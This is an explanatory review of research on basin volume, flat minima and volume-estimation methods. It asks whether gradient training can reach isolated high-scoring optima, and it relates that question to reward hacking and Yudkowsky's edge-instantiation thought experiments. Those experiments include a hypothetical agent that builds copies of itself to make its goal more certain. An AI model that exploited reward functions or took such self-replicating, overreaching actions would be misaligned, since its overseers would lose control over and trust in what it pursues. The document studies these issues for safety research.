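# Basin volume, flat minima and whether gradient training can reach isolated sharp optima

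## The claim that training cannot reach isolated sharp optima

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to improve the network's score on a numerical measure. Many settings of the weights would usually score well, and many researchers hold that training tends to end at settings surrounded by other good ones and to miss those that are isolated. If so, there could be settings with very high scores that training never finds. This matters for AI safety because one long-standing worry is that a network could learn behaviour that nobody wanted but that scores higher than anything the designers had in mind.

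### Gradient descent, sharpness and basins

Parameter space has one axis for each weight, so each point in it is one network. A network with two weights is a point on a plane, and the language models that Qiu, Gan and colleagues train in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) are points in a space with billions of axes. The objective assigns each point a number, either a loss, which training should lower, or a reward, which training should raise. Flipping the sign of a reward turns it into a loss, so the top of a reward peak and the bottom of a loss valley are both optima.

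Gradient descent is the basic method for getting down. With one weight w and a loss L(w), the update rule is

w ← w − η · L′(w)

where L′(w) is the slope at the current weight and η, the step size, is a small number that the engineer picks. With many weights, the gradient (the list of slopes along all the axes) takes the place of L′(w). On the curve L(w) = w² + 1 the slope is 2w. With η = 0.1, a network that starts at w = 5 moves to 4, then to 3.2, then to 2.56, and so closes in on w = 0, where the loss is 1. Each step uses only the slope at the current point. Cold Takes' *Supplement to Why AI alignment could be hard*, a blog post for general readers, contrasts local search of this kind with exhaustive search, which tries every candidate and costs astronomically more.

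The second derivative measures curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. For two or more weights, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures in different directions. For example, the Hessian of L(a, b) = 50a² + ½b² is diagonal, with eigenvalues 100 and 1. Moving 0.1 from the minimum along a raises the loss by 0.5, while the same move along b raises it by only 0.005. The largest eigenvalue, here 100, is the sharpness. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move a fair distance from it. Plain gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η. A Poggio Lab blog post introduces this limit with a one-weight curve much like the one above.

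We can add a pit to that curve at w = 3 by setting the loss to 10,000(w − 3)² wherever this is lower than w² + 1. The loss is 0 at the bottom of the pit, so the best network on the line is there. The curvature in the pit is 20,000, compared with 2 in the surrounding bowl, and the pit extends only about 0.03 to either side. Gradient descent from w = 5 steps over the pit, from 3.2 to 2.56.

A basin is the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays below a stated threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 above each minimum, the bowl's basin is about 1.4 wide and the pit's is about 0.014, a ratio of 100. If the same ratio held along every axis of a network with n weights, the volumes would differ by a factor of 100ⁿ, so even modest differences in width can produce very large differences in volume in large networks.

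A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given training method ends at a given minimum. With very small steps, a network started anywhere to the right of the pit slides down the slope into it, so the pit has an enormous basin of attraction even though its basin is tiny. With η = 0.1 it has practically no basin of attraction, because a network that lands inside flies out at the next step unless it lands exactly on the bottom. The example is also limited to a line, where there is no way around the pit, whereas a space with billions of axes has many. Papers use "basin" in other senses too. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) defines basins as convex regions inside which every local minimum is as low as any other, and its results concern the chance that a random start falls in a good one. Those results are purely geometric and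 don't guarantee that gradient descent gets to the bottom.

### Edge instantiation

The worry about extreme solutions comes from a different literature. In *Edge instantiation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that when someone wants an outcome X and gives an agent a scoring function F that seems to favour X, the maximum of F may lie at an extreme edge of the solution space. The solution there may be a very unnatural instance of X, or not X at all.

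His main example goes back to Bill Hibbard, who suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile and using pictures of smiling people to teach them what a smile is. Yudkowsky replied that the actual result would be a universe tiled with tiny molecular smiley faces. An amount of matter M makes M/s faces of size s, and size didn't count toward the goal, so the AI would maximize the number of faces by making each one as small as the definition of a face allows. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

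Ambiguity alone would do much less harm. Someone who drew at random from everything that counts as a smile might get an odd one, but would have no particular reason to expect a molecular one. The problem arises at or near the exact maximum, and Yudkowsky expects it to be much less severe for less advanced agents, which search fewer options. He does not see asking for less than the maximum as an obvious cure. Suppose an agent gets a score of 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. It can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron. An agent that accepts any plan above 99.9% has no such reason to build the copies, but one optimizing stage somewhere in its planning would be enough to bring the extreme plan back. These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky presents the difficulty of patching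 the problem as a hypothesis.

### The argument and its sources

Somebody who takes the pit as a fair picture of real training can build a reassuring argument on it:

1. Extreme solutions, which score far above the intended ones by unintended means, are rare and narrow.
2. Gradient training favours wide regions of parameter space.
3. So training does not find extreme solutions, however well they score.
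4. So edge instantiation does not threaten trained systems in the way that it threatens an ideal maximizer.

This four-step argument is a reconstruction. Its steps come from different authors, most of whom had other purposes, and nobody seems to have published them together.

The closest thing to this claim is an exchange in the comments on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about the method of Qiu and colleagues. Evolution strategies make copies of a network (30 in this case), add random noise to each copy's weights, score the copies, and shift the original weights towards the noise that scored well. Qiu and colleagues argue that the outcome is harder to hack than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, because the method optimizes a spread of networks rather than a single one. Hacking a reward means finding an exploit, which is behaviour that scores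 highly but fails what the objective was meant to measure. One commenter's intuition was that such a method ends in wider basins and may never sample a very narrow point of high reward. But the same commenter noted that if one sample in a thousand does land on the exploit and scores 100 while the others score 1, the weights move towards it and the next round is more likely to hit it again. Another commenter doubted that exploits are brittle, because "reward hacking" is a human category and there is little reason for it to correspond to how sensitive a network is to noise in its weights.

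That doubt concerns premise 1, for which the published support is recent. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking in language models often corresponds to sharp optima of the reward. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, make a similar argument about image generators, whose training can drift into isolated regions that a reward model scores highly but people do not like. Both teams try to fix training that does reach such optima, so training can evidently reach optima sharp enough to cause trouble. Their work therefore supports premise 1 but counts against step 3. Ackermann and colleagues also leave open whether training can end in regions that are flat and wrong.

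"Rare and narrow" also combines two properties that don't always occur together. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) describes a learning problem in which most solutions are isolated and far apart, like the holes of a golf course, while practical algorithms find a small minority that lie in clusters.

More authors argue for premise 2 than for any other, and their reasons differ. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, argue that flat minima lie in wide basins and that small differences in width become exponentially large differences in volume, so a search is far more likely to land in a wide basin. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) argues from basins of attraction. Networks with random starting weights kept ending at minima that did well on new data, and the paper concludes that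 bad minima attract a negligible share of starting points. Six runs for each network and starting method are weak evidence for this, because they would probably have missed a share of one in fifty. Kent-Dobias (2024), in *Algorithm-independent bounds on complex optimization through the statistics of marginal optima*, gives a physicist's version, in which nearly flat directions enlarge a minimum's basin of attraction. *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent* (2025) attributes the effect to the motion of the weights rather than the volume of the basins, because unstable phases of training push the weights towards flatter minima.

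Huang and colleagues illustrate the step from there to conclusion 3 with an experiment. They trained networks to separate red points from blue ones, where the natural boundary is a circle between two rings. With a wide gap between the rings, the networks found the circle. When the experimenters narrowed the gap, the circle would have had to pass very close to all the points on both rings, so a slight change in the weights would have misclassified many of them. The networks instead drew boundaries that picked out red points separately and kept away from the more numerous blue ones.

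However, the circle is ideal only to a human observer, and nothing in the set-up gives it a much better training loss than its rivals. The bad minima in the volume argument also fit the training data about as well as the good ones. An extreme solution, by contrast, is by definition better on the objective. Step 3 therefore needs the further assumption that width outweighs score, and whether it does depends on the surrounding loss surface. In the one-weight example, making the pit a thousand times deeper would not change the slope outside it. But if the score improves gradually over a long distance leading to the optimum, gradient descent follows that slope, and the narrowness of the last stretch only limits how close it gets to the exact optimum. In cases of edge instantiation, a solution fairly close to the optimum may still be harmful.

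### Three spaces in which a solution can be isolated

A solution is isolated when no other solution lies within a stated distance. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) calls such a solution k-isolated, where k is the distance. Distance has to be measured in some space, and the four-step argument uses three, the spaces of weights, functions and outcomes. Basins and sharpness are defined in the space of weights. Each setting of the weights determines a function, which for an agent that acts is a policy (a rule from situations to actions). The function's outputs lead to outcomes in the world, and molecular smiley faces are extreme in the space of outcomes.

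Suppose a lock opens with one six-digit code out of a million, and the code is printed on a label beside it. A network has one weight w, between −1 and 1. It types the code on the label when w is positive and six zeros otherwise. The open lock is an isolated outcome, since every neighbouring code fails, and "type the code on the label" is a single point in the space of functions. Yet half of the weight space computes that function, so training could hardly miss it. In a second example, the network types the whole number nearest to 999,999 × w, with w between 0 and 1, and the lock opens for any even number. Half of all outcomes now succeed, but the weights that produce them lie in intervals about a millionth wide, with failure on either side of each.

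Ackermann and colleagues prove a link between weights and actions, under assumptions. If a policy outputs a continuous action with Gaussian noise, and the reward varies smoothly with the action, then a maximum that is flat in the weights cannot be too steep in the actions. Their bound on the steepness contains a term L̂/D, where L̂ is the most reward that can be lost by moving within the flat region and D measures how far such a move shifts the action. Where the weights can move without shifting the action, as in the network that reads the label, D is zero and the bound doesn't limit the steepness. The proof also needs a distance between actions, which is hard to define for text. In practice, Kim and Sim flatten the reward separately against changes to an image's pixels and against changes to the generator's weights. A basin in the space of weights also need not correspond to one way of solving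 the task. According to *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, gradient descent may be improving a second algorithm while a plot of the loss shows only the basin of the first.

Most of the mechanisms researchers have studied concern the space of weights. Basin volume, the step-size limit and gradient noise are relevant to premise 2, the preference for wide regions. Reparameterization, which changes the weights without changing the function, bears on whether "narrow" and "wide" in premises 1 and 2 have a fixed meaning. Premise 1 also assumes that optima can be isolated. Work on mode connectivity (the existence of low-loss paths between separately trained networks) and on degenerate minima (where some curvatures are zero) tests that assumption. Measurements of the surroundings of actual exploits test it in the cases that matter for safety. Proofs that algorithms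 miss isolated solutions are relevant to the inference to step 3. Step 4 depends on learned search, in which a trained network compares candidate plans and picks the best by some criterion. Such a network could sit in a very wide basin and still pick an extremely rare plan.

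## How the volume of a basin is defined and measured

The argument that training favours wide regions rests largely on volume. If the loss around a minimum is quadratic, rising with the square of the distance, a short formula gives the volume of the basin.

Put the minimum at the origin, set the loss there to 0, and choose axes along the directions whose curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Moving the weights by x₁ along the first axis, x₂ along the second and so on gives a loss of

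½(λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + … + λₙxₙ²)

where λ₁ to λₙ are the curvatures. The basin is the region where this is at most ε, the threshold. Along axis i alone, the loss reaches ε at a distance of √(2ε/λᵢ). The basin is therefore an ellipsoid with these distances as its radii, and its volume is the volume of a ball of radius 1 times the product of the radii. The product of the curvatures is the determinant of the Hessian H, so

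V = ωₙ · (2ε)^(n/2) / √(det H)

where ωₙ is the volume of the ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. For the earlier example, 50a² + ½b², a threshold of 0.5 gives radii of 0.1 and 1 and an area of π × 0.1, or about 0.31.

For a network with n weights, raising every curvature by 1% multiplies the determinant by 1.01ⁿ and so divides the volume by 1.01^(n/2). The volume shrinks about 145-fold with 1,000 weights and by about two million orders of magnitude with a billion. In both cases each radius is only half a percent shorter, so the two basins would be indistinguishable on a plot.

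The formula gives an infinite volume when any curvature is zero, because the determinant is then zero. This is very common in practice. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give the simple example of a set of handwritten digits in which several pixels are never used, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the network's behaviour on the set. Infinite volumes also arise because multiplying one layer's weights by a number and dividing the next layer's by the same number can leave the network's function unchanged. A penalty on large weights removes the infinities by adding a constant to every curvature, but the volume then depends on the size of the penalty.

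The loss also stops being quadratic far from the minimum. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions. Benchmark scores barely changed up to a certain distance and then collapsed, and the curves were nearly identical across directions. Part of this shape comes from the scoring, since a benchmark only records whether an answer is right, and the curve was smooth when the team measured the likelihood of the answers instead. They also used gradient steps to search for the worst direction, and a short move in that direction destroyed every ability they tested, so a basin can look wide in almost every random direction and still be extremely narrow in a few.

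### The Monte Carlo estimator and poisoned minima

Measuring a basin directly avoids the assumption that it is an ellipsoid. Huang and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Draw a random direction from the minimum, with all directions equally likely.
2. Move along it until the loss reaches the threshold, which they set at 0.1, and record the distance r.
3. Raise r to the power n, the number of weights.
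4. Repeat for 3,000 directions, average the results and multiply by ωₙ.

The radius r is raised to the power n because a thin cone of length r in n dimensions has a volume proportional to rⁿ, just as a thin slice of a pie with radius r has an area proportional to r². Averaging over all directions adds up the volumes of these cones.

Ordinary training did not produce bad minima to compare with the good ones, so the team created some by "poisoning" the loss. A fraction β of each training batch came from a separate set of examples, and the altered loss rewarded the network for misclassifying these examples while still classifying the training examples correctly. On photographs of house numbers, the normal network classified 97.1% of new images correctly and the poisoned one 28.2%, though both were perfect on the training images. The basins of the good minima were larger by at least 10,000 orders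 of magnitude.

A small difference in radius can produce a ratio that large. Huang and colleagues give 269,722 as the number of weights in the same type of network when they used it on another set of images. With that many weights, a basin with radii 9% longer in every direction has a volume 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. Such a ratio would make the bad minima practically unreachable for a method that guessed weights at random, but it doesn't settle whether gradient descent can reach them.

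Gradient descent easily reached the bad minima once the loss was poisoned to reward them. In a toy problem with two classes of points, the team saved the weights after every tenth pass through the data and started the poisoned training from each saved point. Every time, gradient descent found a nearby network that fit the training data almost perfectly but classified less than 53% of new points correctly, when chance is 50%. The poisoned loss rewarded these minima as an objective rewards an exploit, but it also provided a slope leading to them. An exploit might not have such a slope.

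### Why typical samples undershoot

The estimator measures only the part of the basin that straight lines from the minimum can reach without crossing the threshold. Scherlis and Belrose identify this part as a star domain, a set that contains the whole line segment from one central point to every other point in it. If a valley of low loss curves, the estimator leaves out the stretch beyond the bend. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) conclude in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that the method always underestimates the true volume, which is often infinite.

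Even for the star domain, a volume estimate from a realistic number of samples is far too small. Suppose a basin in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of all the radii, about 3.16. But a random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the loss along it rises mostly because of the short ones. Scherlis and Belrose show that the squared distance to the edge is close to the harmonic mean of the squared radii, which small values dominate, so the distance here is about 1.41. Volume scales with the 1,000th power of the radius, so the estimate is too small by a factor of (3.16/1.41)^1000, or about 350 orders of magnitude.

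The estimator is still unbiased, since the average over all possible directions would be exactly right, but almost all of that average comes from directions too rare ever to be drawn. In the example, samples typically scatter by about ten orders of magnitude, so the largest of 3,000 would recover perhaps thirty of the missing 350 orders of magnitude. Averaging a real sample gives practically the same result as taking its largest value, because raising the radii to the power n makes one slightly longer radius outweigh all the others together.

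Large overestimates are very unlikely. The estimate can't be negative and is right on average, so the chance that it exceeds the true volume by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most 1 in 10ᵐ. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat it as a high-confidence lower bound. However, two lower bounds aren't enough to tell which of two volumes is larger. The estimate falls further below the true volume for a basin with very unequal radii than for a rounder one, so the basin with unequal radii could get the smaller estimate even if it is larger.

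Fan and colleagues argue that these problems do little harm if the differences between minima are much larger than the errors. They added wrongly labelled examples to subsets of two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The resulting minima had clearly smaller basins, with a few exceptions on CIFAR-10 when the number of wrong labels was low. The trends looked the same with 50 random directions as with 500. This shows that the results are repeatable, but it is weak evidence against the undershoot, which would affect both sample sizes in nearly the same way.

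Their measurements also show that a basin's volume depends on the dataset as well as the network. Adding data almost always shrank the basins, because weight changes that had made no difference before now worsened the fit to some new example. For simple networks on MNIST, the longest radius fell roughly as the number of training examples to the power −0.18, so training on a thousand times as many images reduced it to about 28% of its original length.

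### Volume as the probability of a random guess

Scherlis and Belrose kept the random directions but defined the region by how closely a network's behaviour matches that of the trained network, rather than by low loss. They measured closeness by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Their usual limit was an average of 0.01 nats, a unit of information based on the natural logarithm. Matching behaviour is a much stricter condition than low loss, since two networks can have equally low losses and give different answers. The condition needs no correct labels, and it works for a network that has not reached a minimum of the loss, because the KL divergence of any network from itself is zero.

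They also replaced ordinary volume with the probability that random initialization lands in the region. Networks usually start with weights drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Under that distribution, the whole parameter space has probability 1, so no region can have infinite measured volume. However, this measure depends on a region's position as well as its size. If the weights grow during training, the network moves to where the Gaussian density is lower, and its measured volume falls even if its surroundings are as wide as before.

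Their main improvement to the sampling is preconditioning, which multiplies each random direction by a matrix that stretches it towards the flatter axes, then divides by a correction factor to keep the average right. In the example with radii of 1 and 10, the ideal matrix would turn the ellipsoid into a ball, and a single sample would give the exact volume. Large networks have too many weights to compute the full Hessian, so the authors used the running average of each weight's squared gradient that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, already keeps. Because overestimates are so unlikely, they could judge a matrix by whether it gave larger volumes. The Adam averages did much better than plain sampling. Oddly, the full Hessian, which they could compute for their smallest network, hardly helped, and they have no firm explanation.

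They tested the method on three networks:

| Network | Weights | Training data | Data for comparing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 4,810 | Handwritten digits | 773 images |
| Variant of ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier | 3.4 million | CIFAR-10 | 1,024 images |
| Pythia 31M, a language model | About 31 million | Text | 20 passages (10,926 tokens) |

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw from Pythia 31M's initialization distribution would land within 0.01 nats of the trained model with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. This is equivalent to about 39 bits of information per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers ordinarily use to store one. The estimated probability may therefore be far too low, or the trained weights may have moved to values that initialization rarely produces, or both. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how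 accurate their estimates are.

Nobody would expect to find Pythia's trained weights by guessing at random, but ordinary training found them. A tiny basin volume therefore doesn't prove that gradient descent can't reach a solution.

The measured volume fell during training. For Pythia, it dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly. ConvNeXt showed the same tendency, which fits the authors' prediction that a network takes more information to describe as it learns more.

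A ConvNeXt poisoned by Huang and colleagues' method ended training with a smaller volume than the normal one, with or without preconditioning. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when the gap between its losses on ordinary new images and on the poison set also widened sharply. The researchers attribute the larger early volume to the poisoning slowing the network's learning, and the later drop to overfitting (learning details that do not carry over to new images). If so, volume reflects how much a network has learned as well as how badly it generalizes, and comparing networks at different stages of training can mislead. At the end of training, the difference in volume appeared even when the researchers used only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

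Scherlis and Belrose also varied the limit on the KL divergence. For small limits, the volume of Pythia's basin grew roughly as the limit to the power n/2, as the quadratic formula predicts. This doesn't show that the region is an ellipsoid, because almost every random direction has some component along a curved axis, and very close to the network that component sets the distance to the edge, however flat the other axes are. Studies of the learning coefficient, the exponent with which volume shrinks as a loss threshold goes to zero, find values below n/2.

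### Estimators that do not follow straight lines

Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, use sampling methods from statistical physics to estimate how much low-loss volume there is at each distance from a trained network. They include every network at a given distance, whether or not the loss stays low along the straight line to it, and weight each one by a factor that falls exponentially with its loss. Uniform sampling would miss nearly all of the low-loss networks, so they start with a large population of sample points and strengthen the preference for low loss in stages. At each stage they copy low-loss points, drop high-loss ones and move the survivors a little.

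The first test of the method used a perceptron, a one-layer classifier for which theory gives the answer in the limit of infinitely many weights. The estimates approached the theoretical curve as the perceptron grew from 40 to 320 weights. Comparing estimates with theory is a better check than repeating them with more samples, though this test covers only a very simple model.

They then measured networks with about 2,500 weights on datasets whose labels were intermixed to varying degrees. With heavily intermixed labels, the low-loss volume shrank sharply near the trained network. Farther out, it shrank slowly and at nearly the same rate for all the datasets. With random labels on MNIST images, the volume grew again over a middle range of distances, although Bae and Jeong caution that the networks there had not regained the ability to classify the training images. A single number can't describe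 the flatness of such a region, because the flatness varies with distance from the trained network.

The Wang–Landau algorithm measures total volume rather than the region around one network. In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) used it to estimate how many weight settings produce each value of the loss in binary networks. Each weight in these networks can take only two values, so measuring volume means counting settings. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a related method that simulates the weights as moving particles.

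*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) counts binary networks by their accuracy on both training and test data. The program keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of accuracies. It repeatedly proposes flipping a few weights, always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimate, and accepts a move to one with a higher estimate with a probability equal to the ratio of the two estimates. After each step it raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes a return less likely and pushes the search towards rare combinations that ordinary sampling would never hit. As the visits even out across combinations, the program raises the estimates by smaller amounts, until they settle in proportion to the true counts.

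Kinds of minima can rank differently by total volume than by the volume of single basins. Fan and colleagues point out that many small minima of a similar kind may together occupy more space than a few large ones. The same could be true of exploits if a network can carry out the same trick in many slightly different ways. Counting on this scale is slow. The longest run by Pakman and colleagues took 645 hours for a network with 151,862 binary weights and a training set of 600 images.

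## Whether training finds solutions in proportion to their volume

Volume supports premise 2, the preference for wide regions, only if training ends in large basins more often than in small ones. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis, but they use the name for at least three different claims.

### Three claims under one name

Suppose one in a thousand draws from a network's initialization distribution fits the training data. Of the draws that fit, 80% compute rule A, which also works on new data, and 20% compute rule B, which fails on new data.

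The most ambitious claim is that training amounts to picking at random from the networks that fit. It would then produce rule A in 80% of runs and rule B in 20%. In Bayesian terms, initialization supplies a prior distribution, and discarding every network that doesn't fit the training set S leaves the posterior distribution. If a function f fits S, its posterior probability is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

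where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, and P(S) is the probability that they compute any function that fits. For rule A this is 0.0008/0.001, or 0.8. Any reliable difference between trained networks and random fitting networks, for example in their average accuracy on new data, would refute the claim that training samples the posterior.

Fan and colleagues make a looser claim, that gradient descent is biased towards minima with large volumes. This claim is consistent with Rule A turning up in 99% of runs or in 60%. A counterexample would be a problem where training regularly ends at one kind of minimum even though another kind, with equally low loss, has more total volume.

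Pakman and colleagues use the name for the claim that, among networks with no training errors, those that generalize (do well on new data) occupy a large volume. The claim would be false if randomly chosen networks with no training errors usually generalized badly. If it is true, even a crude search should find networks that generalize. But the claim isn't about training, so it leaves open whether gradient descent finds solutions in proportion to their volume, and it can't show that gradient descent misses small basins.

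These ideas grew out of work on random networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found in 2019 that networks with random weights compute some functions many orders of magnitude more often than others. They also found that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with its complexity, so random networks tend to compute simple functions. In 2021, Mingard and colleagues argued that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) object that this argument needs infinitely wide networks and so doesn't apply to practical ones.

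### Guess and Check

In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* with a method they call Guess and Check. It draws random sets of weights until one classifies every training example correctly. This samples the posterior exactly, without using gradients.

Pakman and colleagues outline an argument, which they credit to Berchenko and to Buzaglo and colleagues, for why such a blind search can generalize. Suppose that one draw in a million computes the correct rule. That rule always fits, so the search stops after at most a million draws on average. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits n random examples with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is about one in 100 million for 175 examples. The chance that the search stops at such a function before it draws the correct rule is therefore at most about 1%. If the correct rule were a million times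 rarer, about 130 more examples would restore the 1% bound. The bound depends on how often random networks compute the correct rule, which is likely to be more often if the rule is simple, and the number of weights doesn't enter the calculation.

In the main experiment, described in the slides of their talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. The task was to tell two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images apart after training on 2 to 32 examples. Bad solutions existed, since the network could fit the training images perfectly while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. Guess and Check still found networks that performed about as well as those from SGD.

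However, the comparison was between networks with similar training losses, after a correction for the overall size of the weights. According to the slides, SGD would do much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have higher losses. Matching is reasonable for testing whether volume determines which of several solutions with equal loss is found, but it removes one of the ways SGD might differ from random sampling.

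Peleg and Hein traced much of the agreement between SGD and Guess and Check to how Chiang and colleagues initialized SGD. Starting weights between −1 and 1 make the network's outputs large, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss and its gradient are tiny and SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 LeNets with each method from 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With better-scaled starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. Guess and Check did not improve, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number in these networks scales the outputs without changing the classification.

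These results contradict the claim that training samples the posterior, at least for such small problems. They also show that SGD can reach solutions that occupy a small share of the volume. If the better networks had filled most of the fitting region, random draws would have found them more often. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already fit the training images perfectly. SGD still improved almost all of them on new images and ended with networks much like those it reaches from its usual starting points.

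Part of the explanation is that networks with no training errors can still have different losses. SGD keeps lowering the loss after the last error disappears, which tends to move the decision boundary farther from the training images. But loss did not explain everything. After a single pass through the data, the SGD networks had losses similar to those of the guessed networks (accounting for weight scale), and at equal loss the SGD networks still did better on average. The effect of loss matters more for the question of extreme optima, because the networks were already inside the fitting region and reducing the loss further was enough to lead SGD away from where random draws usually land.

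The main limitation is the size of the problems, because Guess and Check soon becomes too slow as the number of examples grows. A random two-class function fits n examples with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1 in 4 billion for 32 examples.

### Estimates for larger training sets

Density estimates avoid this limit by measuring the volume for each combination of training and test results. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used them on a small network that learned to classify points in a spiral. Among networks with zero training error, very high accuracy on new points was the most common result.

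Yang and colleagues extended this to four learning tasks. At low training loss, the networks with the most volume generally did better on new data than those trained by SGD. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough. These results support the claim that networks which generalize occupy most of the volume. But they count against the claim that training samples the posterior, because if it did, the networks trained by SGD would have done as well as those with the most volume.

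*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) describes a more extreme shortfall in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later. Networks that generalize had an even greater volume advantage than in Yang and colleagues' tasks, yet gradient-based training got stuck among networks that did not generalize. The paper compares this to a liquid that cools too quickly and becomes a glass. A toy optimizer based on the Wang–Landau algorithm removed the delay in generalization.

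Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained why Peleg and Hein's results differed from those of Yang and colleagues. They used Wang–Landau counting on networks with binary weights, three designs and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, with all ten classes. For the basic design, which has 75,958 weights, the accuracies on new MNIST digits were as follows:

| Training images | Most common random fitting network | Gradient descent | Gap (percentage points) |
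|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also narrowed on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, from 27.1 to 9.1 points. But for a deeper network on MNIST, the gap fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient training matters most when data are scarce, and that volume explains more as data accumulate. The table supports this when the gap is measured in percentage points, but such gaps tend to shrink anyway as both methods approach 100% accuracy. The ratio of error rates gives mixed evidence that the two methods converge. With 30 images, random networks that fit the training data made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4.

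Trained networks do not match the most common accuracy among fitting networks at any size in the experiment. The number of fitting networks falls very quickly on either side of that accuracy, and faster for larger training sets. A fitting network sampled at random would almost always have an accuracy close to the most common one, so a trained network 13.5 points above it is very unusual among fitting networks.

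### What volume favours in wide and deep networks

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove results for the simpler problem of reconstructing a hidden matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. In their experiments, the matrix has 25 entries and the learner gets 15 measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. Many matrices fit these measurements, but the true one has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. Nine numbers are enough to describe such a matrix, so 15 measurements can be enough to find it.

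The model represents its guess as a product of d matrices, with no other operations in the simplest version. The depth is d, and the width is the size k of the inner matrices. As the width grows, Guess and Check's probability of success approaches that of drawing one set of weights and ignoring the measurements. Each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and in the limit the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so knowing the measured combinations of entries gives no information about the unmeasured ones. For Gaussian starting weights, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

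An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small random weights recovers the matrix when the depth is two and the measurements are suitable. Together, the two theorems give what Alexander and colleagues believe is the first proven case of gradient descent generalizing better than Guess and Check. In this case, the good solutions are a small part of the fitting region, but gradient descent finds them with high probability. The proof fixes the threshold for an acceptable fit while the width grows, so it doesn't rule out that Guess and Check would succeed with a much stricter threshold at each width.

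Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so the product is close to rank one. When the true matrix also has rank one, almost any guess that fits the measurements is close to the true matrix, and the probability of failure shrinks at least as fast as 1/d. This proof also assumes that the model rescales the weights so that the product keeps a fixed size.

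Experiments on image classifiers don't reproduce this pattern. In Peleg and Hein's tests, extra width left Guess and Check mostly unchanged and helped SGD, while extra depth made Guess and Check worse. In Pakman and colleagues' tests, random networks that fit the training data improved with width, and depth had mixed effects. Alexander and colleagues' proofs suggest that no simple rule holds because volume reflects what an architecture computes easily, which may not be what its designers want. For example, a product of many matrices tends towards rank one whatever the true matrix is, and this helps only because the true matrix in their proofs has rank one.

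### Better solutions that small datasets do not reveal

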